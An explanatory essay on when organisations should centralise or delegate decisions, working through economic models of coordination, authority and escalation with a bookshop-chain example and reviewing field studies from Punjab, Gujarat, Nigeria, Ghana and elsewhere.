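In Weitzman's model, the centre gives an instruction and hears nothing back. In practice, managers can report to head office or talk to each other. The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that only a managerial hierarchy could coordinate a large firm. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for decades, left much authority with his division managers and in 1923 set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas. In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) built a model to find out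 when each view is right.

Take two neighbouring bookshops that share a delivery van. Each town has its own best closing time, θ₁ or θ₂, which only the local manager knows. If the shops close at d₁ and d₂, the first shop loses

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)².

The first term is the loss from closing at the wrong time for the town. The second is the loss from closing at a different time from the other shop, and δ (delta) measures how much this difference matters. The second shop's loss has the same form. Head office wants to minimise the sum of the two shops' losses. Each manager gives his own shop's loss a weight of λ (lambda) and the other shop's a weight of 1 − λ, where λ is between 1/2 and 1. At 1/2 he has no bias, and at 1 he cares only about his own shop.

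Head office can decide who sets the closing times, but it can't commit in advance to how it will respond to the managers' reports. Under centralisation, both managers send their reports to head office, which sets both times. Under decentralisation, the managers send reports to each other and each sets his own closing time.

Suppose δ is 1, both managers have λ = 1, and the first manager's town needs its shop open two hours later than usual. If head office learns this and expects nothing unusual in the other town, it keeps the first shop open 1 hour 12 minutes later than usual and the other shop 48 minutes later. The first manager would like his shop to stay open longer than that, and he would get closest to what he wants if head office believed his town needed three extra hours rather than two. If he is talking to the other manager instead, he would like the other manager to believe the first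 town needed six extra hours, because the other shop would then stay open two hours later and both shops would match what the first town needs.

In general, a manager would like to exaggerate his town's departure from the usual time by a proportion of

(2λ − 1)δ/(λ + δ) to head office, and

(2λ − 1)(λ + δ)/(λ(1 − λ) + δ) to the other manager.

As δ rises, the first proportion rises and the second falls. When coordination matters more, head office pays less attention to what each town needs and imposes a compromise, so each manager has more reason to overstate his case to head office. But the managers also become more willing to move towards each other, so they have less reason to mislead each other.

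The urge to exaggerate makes reports vague, as it did with book orders. Here a manager in an ordinary town has no reason to mislead anyone, so reports are precise near the usual closing time and become coarser towards the extremes. If b is the proportion by which he would like to exaggerate, his report leaves the listener with a fraction b/(3 + 4b) of the original variance. The table applies formulas from Alonso and colleagues and assumes that the managers use the most informative language available. The last two columns show how much the loss exceeds that of a fully informed head office.

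| Weight on own shop (λ) | Importance of coordination (δ) | Variance left after reporting to head office | Variance left after reporting to the other manager | Extra loss if head office decides | Extra loss if managers decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3.6% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 23.4% | 16.2% | 10.3% |
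| 1 | 1 | 10.0% | 18.2% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 12.9% | 15.6% | 14.5% | 20.4% |

Managers always tell head office more than they tell each other, because head office cares about both shops. Decentralisation can still work better, because each manager can act on what he knows about his own town without having to report it. Alonso and colleagues prove that it works better for every positive δ if λ is below 17/28, which means a manager gives his own shop less than about 1.5 times the weight he gives the other. It also works better for any λ if coordination matters little enough (δ below about 0.19 when λ = 1). Head office should make the decisions only if coordination matters a good deal and the managers are strongly biased.

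The result is good evidence that important coordination does not always call for a central decision, but it is a weaker argument for decentralising. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 4, the two arrangements are almost equally good, and as δ grows without limit they become identical, because everyone then wants both shops to close at the average of the two best times. The practical advice is to consider the managers' bias before considering how much coordination matters. Paying managers partly on each other's results would reduce the bias but weaken their reason to work hard for their own shops.

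Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors and PepsiCo as apparent successes for decentralised coordination. PepsiCo let the heads of Pizza Hut, Taco Bell and KFC decide for themselves what to do jointly. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since nobody knows how either firm would have done under tighter central control.

### Units that differ in importance

The two shops in this example are the same size and lose equally when their hours differ. In *Governing Adaptation*, Rantakari (2008) studied unequal units, such as a small division developing a new product alongside a large one with an established product. He found that neither full centralisation nor full decentralisation is best when the units differ enough.

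In an earlier version, published in *Essays in Organizational Economics* (2007), Rantakari describes two intermediate arrangements. Under *directional authority*, one local agent makes both decisions. This can be the best arrangement when one unit cares mainly about coordination. For example, a café inside a bookshop gains little by being open when the shop is shut, while the shop can manage without the café. The shop manager should set both closing times. He will favour the shop, but the two will keep the same hours.

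Under *partial centralisation*, head office takes over one unit's decision and leaves the other unit's decision with its local agent. Head office can take over the unit that needs coordination less, which improves decisions and preserves more of the organisation's ability to adapt than taking over both would. In other cases, it should take over the unit that needs coordination more, because this makes honest communication easier.

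Head office therefore needs to ask which unit suffers when the two don't match, because knowing that coordination is important doesn't settle who should decide.

### Giving each manager a range that depends on the other's report

A centre that can commit to a rule can also make each agent's permitted range of actions depend on what the other agent reports. *Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) studies this arrangement with two agents who each care only about local conditions and a centre that also wants their actions to be close. Both agents report what they need before the centre sets their ranges. An agent can't widen his own range by lying, so he may as well tell the truth.

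Suppose the best closing time in each town is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 pm to 10 pm, and head office gives equal weight to the difference between the two shops' closing times and to each shop's difference from its town's best time. If one manager reports 7.30 pm, the other may choose any time from 6.40 to 8.20. The range moves later if the first manager reports a later time and earlier if the report is earlier, but it always includes 7 pm to 8 pm.

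These limits come from considering both managers together. If one town needs 5 pm and the other 10 pm, the early town's report limits the late shop to 8 pm. The early shop then has to be close enough to 8 pm rather than 10 pm, so head office only has to move it to 7 pm. If both towns need 9 pm, both managers get it.

On a scale where the five hours run from 0 to 1, head office loses 0.071 on average. It would lose 0.167 if it either left both managers free or made both shops close at 7.30. Even a fully informed head office would lose 0.056, because the two aims conflict to some extent.

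But commitment doesn't guarantee a better result than asking. If head office asks both managers and then sets the times as it thinks best, it loses 0.067, slightly less than under the ranges, when they use the most informative language available, and 0.083 when they say only "early" or "late". Gan and colleagues look for rules under which honesty is best for each manager whatever the other says, and they acknowledge that a less demanding condition might allow a better rule. The advantage of the ranges is that managers don't have to guess what their colleagues will say or settle on a shared language.

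Head office must keep to the rule even when it would rather not. If the managers report 7 pm and 8 pm, the rule gives them those times, though head office would now prefer 7.20 and 7.40. It should also set the times itself from the reports and not let managers choose again. Otherwise a manager who wants 5 pm and one who wants 10 pm could each report the other's time, and each would get a range that includes the time he wants. If head office applies the ranges directly to the reports, no joint lie can help one manager without hurting the other.

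When coordination becomes more important, both shops' ranges shrink. When one shop's fit with its town becomes more important, its range grows and the other's shrinks, because the other has to do more of the adjusting. If head office doesn't care at all whether one shop suits its town, that shop should copy the other's closing time.

### Deciding which spillovers need a central decision

Head office can start by asking each manager which decisions made elsewhere lost him time, money or customers in the past year, because the managers who made those decisions may not notice the effects. For each of these decisions, it can then estimate how much a typical change by one unit costs or saves the others, and leave the decision alone if the amount is small.

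For the rest, head office should find out which way the effect runs and whether the units have a solution that suits them all. A guide to climate-adaptation policy from PIK, a German climate research institute, makes a similar distinction. It recommends communication where the parties can solve the problem by coordinating, as when they share a river basin. It recommends regulation or economic incentives where the effect runs one way and coordination offers no solution, because the person causing the harm has nothing to gain from an agreement and talking is unlikely to be enough.

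| Decision | Spillover | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Window display | Hardly affects other shops. | The local manager decides. |
| Closing times of two shops that share a van | Both lose if the times differ. | The managers talk and decide, unless they care little about each other's shops. |
| Café hours inside a shop | The café depends on the shop much more than the shop depends on it. | The shop manager sets both. |
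| Copies of a title that the publisher can't reprint in time | A copy in one shop is a copy less for another. | Head office fixes the total and lets shops trade copies. |
| Dates of an author's tour | She can be in only one town at a time, and each manager wants the best evening. | Head office sets the timetable after asking for preferences. |
| Software that records sales and stock | One incompatible system spoils the figures for the whole chain. | Head office decides. |

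Even when the spillover is large, head office should take over a decision only if the chain loses more from poor coordination between managers than it would from poor local fit under a central decision. Suppose the two shops' different hours cost $300 a month in waiting time and overtime, and a common closing time would cost $500 a month in lost sales. Head office should then leave the hours alone or look for a cheaper fix, such as giving the driver a key. If managers agree on closing times and then keep breaking the agreement, that suggests their bias is larger than head office thought. Head office probably knows too little about the towns to make the decision if it imposes a common time and then keeps granting exceptions.

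The list can miss spillovers that the division of authority itself creates. *Information Technology and Organization Design* models a mixed design in which a central authority makes the investments that serve everyone and local units make their own. Each kind of investment makes the other more valuable, and everyone invests too little. Because of coordination costs, the mixed design can do worse than full centralisation, full decentralisation, or both. For example, suppose head office buys the stock software and each manager decides how much to train staff to use it. A manager who expects poor software will cut back on training, which gives head office less reason to pay for a better system. It may then be better to give both decisions to the same party, even if a different party would be the better choice for one of them taken alone.

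## Keeping to the division: overruling and escalation

A division of decisions can fail in practice while the written rules stay the same. A chain can announce that shop managers choose their own stock and find a year later that head office still chooses it, because a regional director rings every manager who orders something unusual. Conversely, if a regional buyer has to approve every order and 300 reach her on a Friday afternoon, she will sign nearly all of them, and the managers will in effect decide.

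### How an uninformed centre loses control

Suppose a shop has an empty room upstairs that could become a café, a children's section, a second-hand department or a meeting place for book clubs. Some of these would lose money, some would make the manager miserable, and at first nobody knows which. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this kind of decision. The centre and the local agent each put effort into investigating the options, and each learns either everything about them or nothing. The centre learns everything with probability E, and the agent with probability e.

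If the centre has formal authority and its investigation succeeds, it picks its own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent's investigation succeeds, he proposes his favourite and the centre accepts, because that option is better for the centre on average than doing nothing, and any other choice would be a guess that could turn out very badly. The agent then has real authority, although the centre could still refuse. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) points out that an AI system can gain real authority in a similar way if it draws up the options and frames the trade-offs, even when managers keep formal sign-off.

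The right to overrule also affects how hard the agent looks. Let his favourite be worth 1 to him, and let β (beta) be the share of this that he still gets when the centre's favourite goes ahead. His effort costs him e²/2. If the centre can overrule him, his discovery matters only when the centre has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. His expected payoff is

βE + (1 − E)e − e²/2,

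and it is highest at e = 1 − E. If he has the right to decide, his discovery always counts. When he finds nothing, he takes the centre's suggestion if it has one, so his payoff is

e + (1 − e)βE − e²/2,

which is highest at e = 1 − βE. With E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, his effort is 0.4 if the centre can overrule him and 0.7 if he decides. Aghion and Tirole call this effort *initiative*.

When the centre delegates, it gets more initiative from the agent but loses control over the choice. If the centre's favourite option is worth 1 to it and the agent's favourite is worth α (alpha), delegation is better for the centre once α exceeds about 0.78. When α is 0.5, the centre gets 0.68 on average if it can overrule and 0.53 if the agent decides, so the extra initiative doesn't make up for the lost control. When α is 0.9, it gets 0.74 if it can overrule and 0.81 if the agent decides.

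These figures leave out the cost of the centre's own investigation and hold E at 0.6, but a centre that has given up a decision has less reason to study it. Suppose α is 0.5 and investigating costs the centre (2/3)E², which makes 0.6 its best choice while it can overrule. After subtracting that cost, the centre is left with 0.44. If it delegates, it investigates less, so the agent investigates more, which gives the centre even less reason to investigate. This continues until the agent finds out for certain and the centre doesn't investigate at all. The centre then gets 0.5, so it does better by delegating. The example is extreme, because Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody finds it worthwhile to reach certainty, but delegating saves the centre effort in their model too.

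The centre should keep decisions it already understands. If its chance of knowing the answer is at least α, then after delegating it would prefer the agent to find nothing and follow the centre's suggestion, so the centre may as well decide for itself.

A referee raised a good objection to the claim that delegation increases initiative. The manager might already know, without investigating, of an option that suits him but harms the chain, such as using the room for storage. If storage is worth 0.7 to him, he gains only 0.3 by finding his real favourite, and his effort falls to 0.3, less than when head office could overrule him. Aghion and Tirole reply that the centre should rule out such options in advance, or keep a veto over them if it can recognise them only later. Delegating with a few prohibitions may therefore produce more initiative than delegating without any.

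Their argument also applies only to some kinds of checking. When both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with stealing from the till, closer checking makes people behave better. Closer checking discourages effort when the agent's job is to find out what would be right, because the agent's work is useless if the centre finds the answer itself.

### Why an overloaded centre can get more initiative

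If the regional director takes on more shops, she has less time to investigate each one. Suppose her chance of knowing the best use of the room falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The manager's effort then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, although she can still overrule him. Overloading her in this way helps the chain only when the two sides want much the same thing. With α at 0.9, the chain's average benefit rises from 0.74 to 0.78, even before counting the time she saves, but with α at 0.5 it falls from 0.68 to 0.52.

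Aghion and Tirole also show that, in their model, the best size for a boss's team always leaves her overloaded, meaning that she has so many subordinates that one more would reduce profit if nobody's effort changed. She accepts this because each extra subordinate makes all the others work harder. Promising to play golf instead of checking their work wouldn't have the same effect, because once the work was done she would be tempted to come back and check it. Her subordinates can believe she won't check if she has twenty other shops to look after.

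Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up some of its remaining life, so the centre checks briefly and then accepts the proposal. Good measures of performance also shift real authority downwards, because a manager whose pay depends on profit looks harder for good projects and the centre has less reason to second-guess him. Aghion and Tirole cite Chandler's observation that General Electric in the 1980s ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, with little attention from the corporate office. The office was much more involved in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to tie to pay.

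But a manager with real authority has a reason to keep what he knows from his boss. Suppose he has notes that would make her investigation easier. If they help her find the answer, he gets β from her favourite, but he loses the chance, e, of getting his own favourite accepted. He therefore shares the notes only if β is larger than e. With β at 0.5, he shares them when his effort, e, is 0.4 and hides them when it is 0.8. A manager with the formal right to decide has no such reason to hide them in this model, since her findings can help him and she can't use them to overrule him.

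### When a promise not to overrule is credible

So far we have assumed that the centre can hand over formal authority permanently. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this can't happen inside a firm, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can delegate only informally, by promising not to interfere, and it has to be a promise she will want to keep.

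A boss will want to keep her promise if she would lose more in future by breaking it than she gains today. In the standard example, if head office has promised the manager with b = 0.1 a free choice, it can reduce its loss by b², or 0.01, by cutting his order by ten copies. But once managers learn that head office changes their orders, those orders become cheap talk, and the loss per order rises from 0.010 to 0.031. Breaking the promise therefore saves 0.01 once but adds 0.021 to the loss on every later order, so head office will keep its promise if it gives each order at least a third as much weight as the one before.

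If b is 0.2, head office gains 0.04 by cutting an order but still loses 0.021 on each later order. To keep its promise, it now has to give each order at least about two-thirds as much weight as the one before. A larger bias therefore makes the promise harder to keep as well as less valuable.

The promise is most at risk when something unusual happens. If head office gives each order 90% of the weight of the one before, the trust of the manager with b = 0.1 is worth about 0.19 to it, which is 19 times what it could save by cutting an ordinary order. But a large discount from a publisher might be worth more than that trust. Promises are also weak when the chief executive is about to leave, when the chain is for sale, or when the decision comes up only once every ten years.

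As in Alonso and Matouschek, the calculation assumes that everyone eventually finds out what the town needed and what head office did. If managers can't tell whether head office cut an order or the publisher ran short, head office can break its promise without losing their trust. So a centre that wants its managers to believe its promises should record every overruling where they can see it.

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon became famous in the early 1990s for its "spaghetti organization", which had very little hierarchy. Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, uses the rise and decline of this design to argue that such designs are inherently hard to sustain, because managers can't credibly commit to staying out of decisions they have delegated. One case can't show how common the problem is. In a later post, *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss suggests that unions,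 concern for reputation and the distance between layers of a steep hierarchy can make it harder for bosses to intervene. If he is right, removing layers to give people more freedom may give them less, because it brings their bosses closer to the work.

A more limited promise may be more realistic. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling only when a decision would do serious harm, and who leaves smaller matters alone even when she knows a better answer. The centre can also let people act without approval and step in afterwards. If changing the upstairs room back would cost $5,000, head office will reverse a choice that would lose it $20,000 but not one that would lose it $2,000. The manager can count on this without trusting head office, because reversing the smaller mistake would cost more than it saved.

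If even a limited promise isn't credible, the chain could sell the shop to its manager and supply it under contract. The manager would then have a decision right that head office can't take back. Alonso and Matouschek find that such outsourcing can be best only for a centre that cares little enough about the future. A more patient centre can do better by promising discretion up to a limit.

### Passing up what the local agent can't handle

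*Escalation* means passing a case upward because it exceeds the local agent's knowledge or authority. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why organisations rely on it. Finding the person who can solve a problem takes time and effort, so it makes sense for workers to learn to solve the most common problems themselves and take the rest to specialists. A bookshop assistant uses his knowledge of refunds every day, but most assistants would never need to know the import rules for antique maps.

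Suppose each assistant meets one problem an hour and can solve a share F of them. He takes the rest to a manager, who spends h hours on each question. With n assistants, the manager spends nh(1 − F) hours on questions in every hour, which can't exceed 1. So one manager can support at most

1/(h(1 − F))

assistants. If a question takes six minutes, h is 0.1, and a manager can support 50 assistants when they solve 80% of their problems and 100 when they solve 90%. A modest improvement in what assistants know doubles the manager's reach, because it halves the number of questions.

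The formula can also be used to estimate what training is worth. Each assistant takes up 2% of a manager's time when F is 80%, and 1% when F is 90%. If a manager costs $100,000 a year, training that raises F from 80% to 90% is worth up to $1,000 a year for each assistant.

A manager with the full 50 assistants has no spare time, so any cluster of questions causes a delay that she can't make up. If questions arrive at random and vary widely in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from asking to getting an answer. With F at 80%, that time is half an hour for 40 assistants and five hours for 49. After five hours, the customer has left and the assistant has learned not to ask. The centre should therefore give each manager well under the maximum number of assistants.

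Assistants are often unsure whether their answer is right, so they also need to know when to ask the manager. An assistant should ask if the expected cost of a mistake is more than the cost of the manager's time. If her time is worth $60 an hour, a six-minute question costs $6. An assistant with a one-in-five chance of being wrong about a $20 refund should decide for himself, because the expected cost of a mistake is only $4. If he is equally unsure about a $500 bulk order, he should ask, because the expected cost is $100. Under a rule that sends up only "difficult" cases, he would handle both the same way, because he is equally unsure about each.

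Tools that answer questions don't necessarily let a manager support more people. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) adds to this kind of hierarchy an AI system that answers workers' questions up to some level of difficulty. Experts check its answers, replace the wrong ones, and handle the questions beyond it. Suppose the system can handle all but the hardest 10% of problems, an expert takes 0.04 hours to check an answer, and one answer in ten is wrong. If workers still solve 80% of problems themselves, an expert can support 67 workers instead of 50. But when help is easy to get, the firm has less reason to train its workers. If they solve only 50% of problems themselves, the expert has far more answers to check per worker and can support only 33 workers. The firm may still be better off because it spends less on training.

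Some designers of AI agents now build escalation into the software. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), the cheapest model likely to manage a task tries it first, and the next tier up reviews the result. If the attempt fails, the reviewer returns it with comments and the model tries again. A second failure moves the task up one tier, and it can eventually reach the person in charge. Garicano's workers pass a problem up when they can't solve it, whereas here the reviewer decides whether an attempt has failed, so escalation doesn't depend on a confidently wrong model detecting its own mistake. The design also stores the person's answers as standing decisions, which the agent reads each time it starts work, so it needn't ask the same question twice.

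### Signs that people have stopped following the division

If head office keeps changing orders that managers are supposed to decide, it should check whether the changes help. It can compare the original and changed orders with what the town turned out to need. If the changed orders are usually better, head office knows more than it assumed when it delegated, and it should take the decision back openly. Managers would then stop spending time on orders that somebody else rewrites. If the changes don't help, the regional directors should stop making them.

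A low number of overrulings is weak evidence that subordinates really decide, because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, they censor their own proposals. Aghion and Tirole suggest looking at whom others in the organisation try to win over. If publishers' sales representatives take the regional director to lunch and ignore the shop managers, she probably chooses the books. Head office could also ask a few managers what they would have ordered if nobody could have changed their orders.

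Approving without reading is often sensible for someone who knows less than the person asking, but it is dangerous when other people rely on the check. A finance director may pay invoices without checking them because he believes the buyer has examined every order. Head office can test whether she does by occasionally sending her an order with an extra zero and cancelling it before it reaches the publisher. If she approves it, she has too many orders to read, and it would be better to send her only the large ones and a random sample of the rest. Orders that keep arriving an hour before the publisher's deadline are also suspicious, since a manager who expects a refusal has a reason to leave her no time to read them.

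Questions that people hold back are harder to find, because an assistant who guesses and one who knows both ask fewer questions, and both appear to raise F. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses the *authority gradient*, the difference in standing between a senior and a junior person. A steep gradient can keep the junior person from voicing concerns. The senior person may also overestimate what the junior knows and leave too much out of the instructions. After a mistake, the manager should ask whether anyone had doubts at the time. She should also review some cases that nobody brought to her, especially from new assistants who never ask anything.

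When assistants bring the manager too many questions, she soon runs out of time. If F falls to 50%, she can support only 20 assistants instead of 50. The usual reason for asking too much is probably that the organisation blames people for wrong decisions but not for unnecessary questions. She could find out which questions are unnecessary by requiring a proposed answer with each one. If she reads the last 50 proposals on refunds under $100 properly and accepts 48 of them, the assistants should decide those refunds themselves.

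## What studies of firms, public bodies and laboratories found

The models are hard to test because the people with the most freedom may also be the best managers. Few governments or firms will agree to assign extra authority at random. Most of the other evidence compares organisations that differ in many ways besides who decides.

### Removing an approver in Punjab

Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a subordinate who can't be overruled will work harder to find good options. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) tested a real transfer of authority with the government of Punjab, Pakistan. The study covered 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who buy supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. A monitor in the Accountant General's office normally has to approve each purchase before the supplier is paid.

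The experimenters randomly assigned the officers to four groups. The first group got more autonomy. Its officers had cash they could spend without advance approval, and there was a shorter list of documents a monitor could demand for their other purchases. The second group could earn bonuses for getting good value. The third got both the autonomy and the chance of bonuses, and the fourth carried on as before.

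Autonomy alone cut prices by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on prices on average, and lowered them only where the monitor did not delay approvals.

A bonus can make an officer want to find cheap paper, but he can't do much about the price if suppliers charge extra because they expect to wait months for their money. Autonomy changes what he is able to do, so performance pay and autonomy aren't simply substitutes. The standard example might suggest that they are, because in it a payment that removes the bias also removes the need for a cap.

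In the two-person models, the centre itself checks the local agent, but Punjab's monitors are subordinates too, with their own reasons for delaying. The government therefore had to compare the damage an officer might do with the damage his monitor was already doing, and an officer with a considerable bias may still be the better choice.

An earlier study of Italian purchasing suggests part of the reason the officers didn't use their freedom to take bribes. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) separated waste that benefits the buyer, such as a bribe, from waste that benefits nobody, such as paying too much through ignorance or red tape. It attributed 83% of estimated waste to the second kind. It also found that central government bodies paid at least 22% more for equivalent goods than semi-autonomous ones. If most waste benefits nobody, a control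 aimed at bribery can easily cost more than it saves.

The Punjab result comes from standardised goods, though. An analyst can later compare the prices paid for similar reams of paper, and the officers presumably knew that. The 9% figure is much weaker evidence about buying a bridge or a consultant's advice.

### What inspectors know

Jensen and Meckling's argument implies that an organisation wastes specific knowledge when it takes a decision away from the person who has that knowledge. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes close to testing this. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send its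 inspectors.

The extra visits lowered pollution only slightly, even though the plants already had equipment that cuts pollution sharply when they run it and the regulator sometimes shuts down a bad offender. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* attributes this to the regulator punishing only the worst polluters, most of which it was already visiting. The random visits turned up many more plants with readings above the limit or twice the limit, but no more above five or ten times the limit. An average plant would have escaped a penalty even if an inspector had come every day, so it had no reason to change its behaviour.

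Duflo and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and estimated that an inspection the regulator chooses to make reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate is less certain than the experimental result, because no group of plants received extra visits chosen by the regulator. Random selection is also a low standard for comparison. The regulator judged a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks of about thirty minutes each, and Duflo and colleagues describe its information as poor. A formula using better data might do better than both the regulator's choices and random selection.

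In the same state, taking away plants' choice of auditor had the opposite effect. Gujarat required certain plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors systematically reported readings just below the limit when the true ones were higher. The experimenters assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

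Random assignment wasted the inspectors' knowledge of the plants, but it freed the auditors from having to please their customers. Before a centre removes a choice, it needs to find out whether people have been using that choice to apply their knowledge or to serve their own interests.

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) measured local knowledge more directly in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*. Paraguay's agriculture ministry was giving its rural advisers phones that recorded their location, so that supervisors could check on them. Before the researchers allocated the phones at random, they asked the supervisors which advisers should have one first. The advisers they named responded more to being monitored, so the supervisors did know something useful. The value of that knowledge depended on how well the ministry could choose advisers from its own data and on how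 many phones it had, since with enough phones for every adviser it would not need to choose.

Gujarat later ran an experiment in which the centre set a goal and let local plants decide how to meet it. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied a market in permits to emit soot and dust in the city of Surat. The regulator fixed total emissions for the plants in the market, and each plant decided how much to emit and bought or sold permits to cover it. Those plants emitted 20% to 30% less than plants that stayed under the old rules, and 99% of them held enough permits. Part of that reduction reflects the total the regulator chose rather than the freedom it gave plants. The estimate that the market achieved the same emissions at 11% lower cost is a better measure of what that freedom was worth. The market also depended on devices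 that measured emissions continuously, so the regulator had improved its monitoring before it gave plants this choice.

### Comparing organisations that already differ

Non-experimental studies can cover many more organisations and larger decisions. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) combined a survey of management practices in Nigeria's civil service with independent engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave staff more autonomy finished more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring finished fewer. In an earlier version of the paper (Rasul and Rogger, 2013), completion rates were 18% higher where autonomy was one standard deviation greater, and 14% lower for the same difference in incentives and monitoring.

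Rasul (2017) reports the same pattern in Ghana's civil service, using different measures of both management and results, so the Nigerian finding is unlikely to be an artefact of one survey. But both findings are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Ministers may send monitors to agencies that are already failing, and capable staff may insist on autonomy.

In *Management, Organizational Performance, and Task Clarity*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2021) found that the negative link between monitoring and finished work in the Ghanaian data was weaker for tasks that could be clearly specified in advance. This is a clue to why monitoring might do harm, and it fits Aghion and Tirole's view of when closer checking discourages effort.

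Kala (2024) studied much bigger decisions in *The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes*. The Indian government let the boards of some state-owned companies make large investments and form joint ventures without first asking a ministry. These companies then invested more, and their sales and profits grew. Only companies that met financial conditions qualified, so they were already among the healthier state companies. Kala compares changes over time to deal with this, but the result is still weak evidence of what would happen if the government gave a loss-making company the same freedom.

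Another prediction is that delegation becomes more valuable as the centre grows more uncertain. The financial crisis of 2008 provided a test because it made old sales forecasts unreliable. It also gave head offices a reason to take control, since plant managers are reluctant to close their own plants. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, used data on firms in ten rich countries and on American factories to measure how much power plant managers had before the crisis over decisions such as investment, hiring and new products. In the industries the crisis hit hardest, firms that had delegated more did better than centralised ones.

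Decentralisation was measured before the crisis, so the crisis can't have caused it. Decentralised firms may still have differed in some other way that helped them, such as having better managers. The finding is also a comparison between industries, and Aghion, Bloom and colleagues expect decentralisation to be the wrong choice in many calmer settings. The finding doesn't show that firms should decentralise once a crisis has begun.

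Garicano's account of escalation predicts that workers will ask for help less often if a tool helps them solve problems themselves, but will ask more and decide less if it only makes asking easier. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) tested this on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used planning software that gave them data on production and sales. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both had less where the firm had an internal data network that made communication easier.

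A firm might buy planning software because it has already decided to decentralise. To address this, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues used the distance between each firm and the place where such software originated, which affects how likely the firm is to adopt it but should not affect who makes its decisions. For communication, they used differences in telecommunication costs caused by regulation. Both results became stronger with these methods. The communication result supports what German officers suspected about the radio, though a factory's questions are probably easier to put into a short message than a battalion's.

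### Where discretion did harm

The models recommend keeping a decision when the agent's bias outweighs his knowledge. Several studies have found agents in that position.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could hire people against the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because of something they noticed in interviews, those who made the most should have hired staff at least as good as everyone else's. They may have favoured candidates they liked, or they may have been bad at judging applicants. The result doesn't show which, but either way the firms would have done better to allow fewer exceptions.

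The evidence on stocking decisions is more mixed, and closer to the bookshop example. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of car parts. Letting merchants override the retailer's software reduced profitability by almost 6%. Their changes helped with products whose sales were still growing, where past data are a poor guide, but did harm with older products. A bookshop chain might reasonably expect its managers to make better stocking decisions than the software for a first novel by a local author, and worse ones for a dictionary.

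Managers can also know things that could be built into the software. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examined five supermarkets where managers kept changing the software's orders. The software did not account for the cost of filling shelves on busy days, so the managers moved deliveries to quieter days, when staff had time. Once the researchers understood this, they could write a rule that balanced the workload better than the managers had. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, watching the managers had turned specific knowledge into general knowledge, which weakened the case for leaving the decision to the shop.

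An average can hide large differences between people with the same authority. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, and seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A court that abolished overrides would lose this group's knowledge, so it would be better to look at each judge's record, if there are enough cases.

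A Hungarian reform removed the duty to hold an open auction for public contracts below a certain expected value. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that many agencies then set the expected value just under the threshold. He concludes that their extra discretion led to higher prices and less productive contractors. This appears to be the reverse of Punjab's experience, but the two reforms removed different constraints. Punjab removed a monitor who added delay, while Hungary removed competition between suppliers, which had restrained the buyers without anyone having to judge their decisions.

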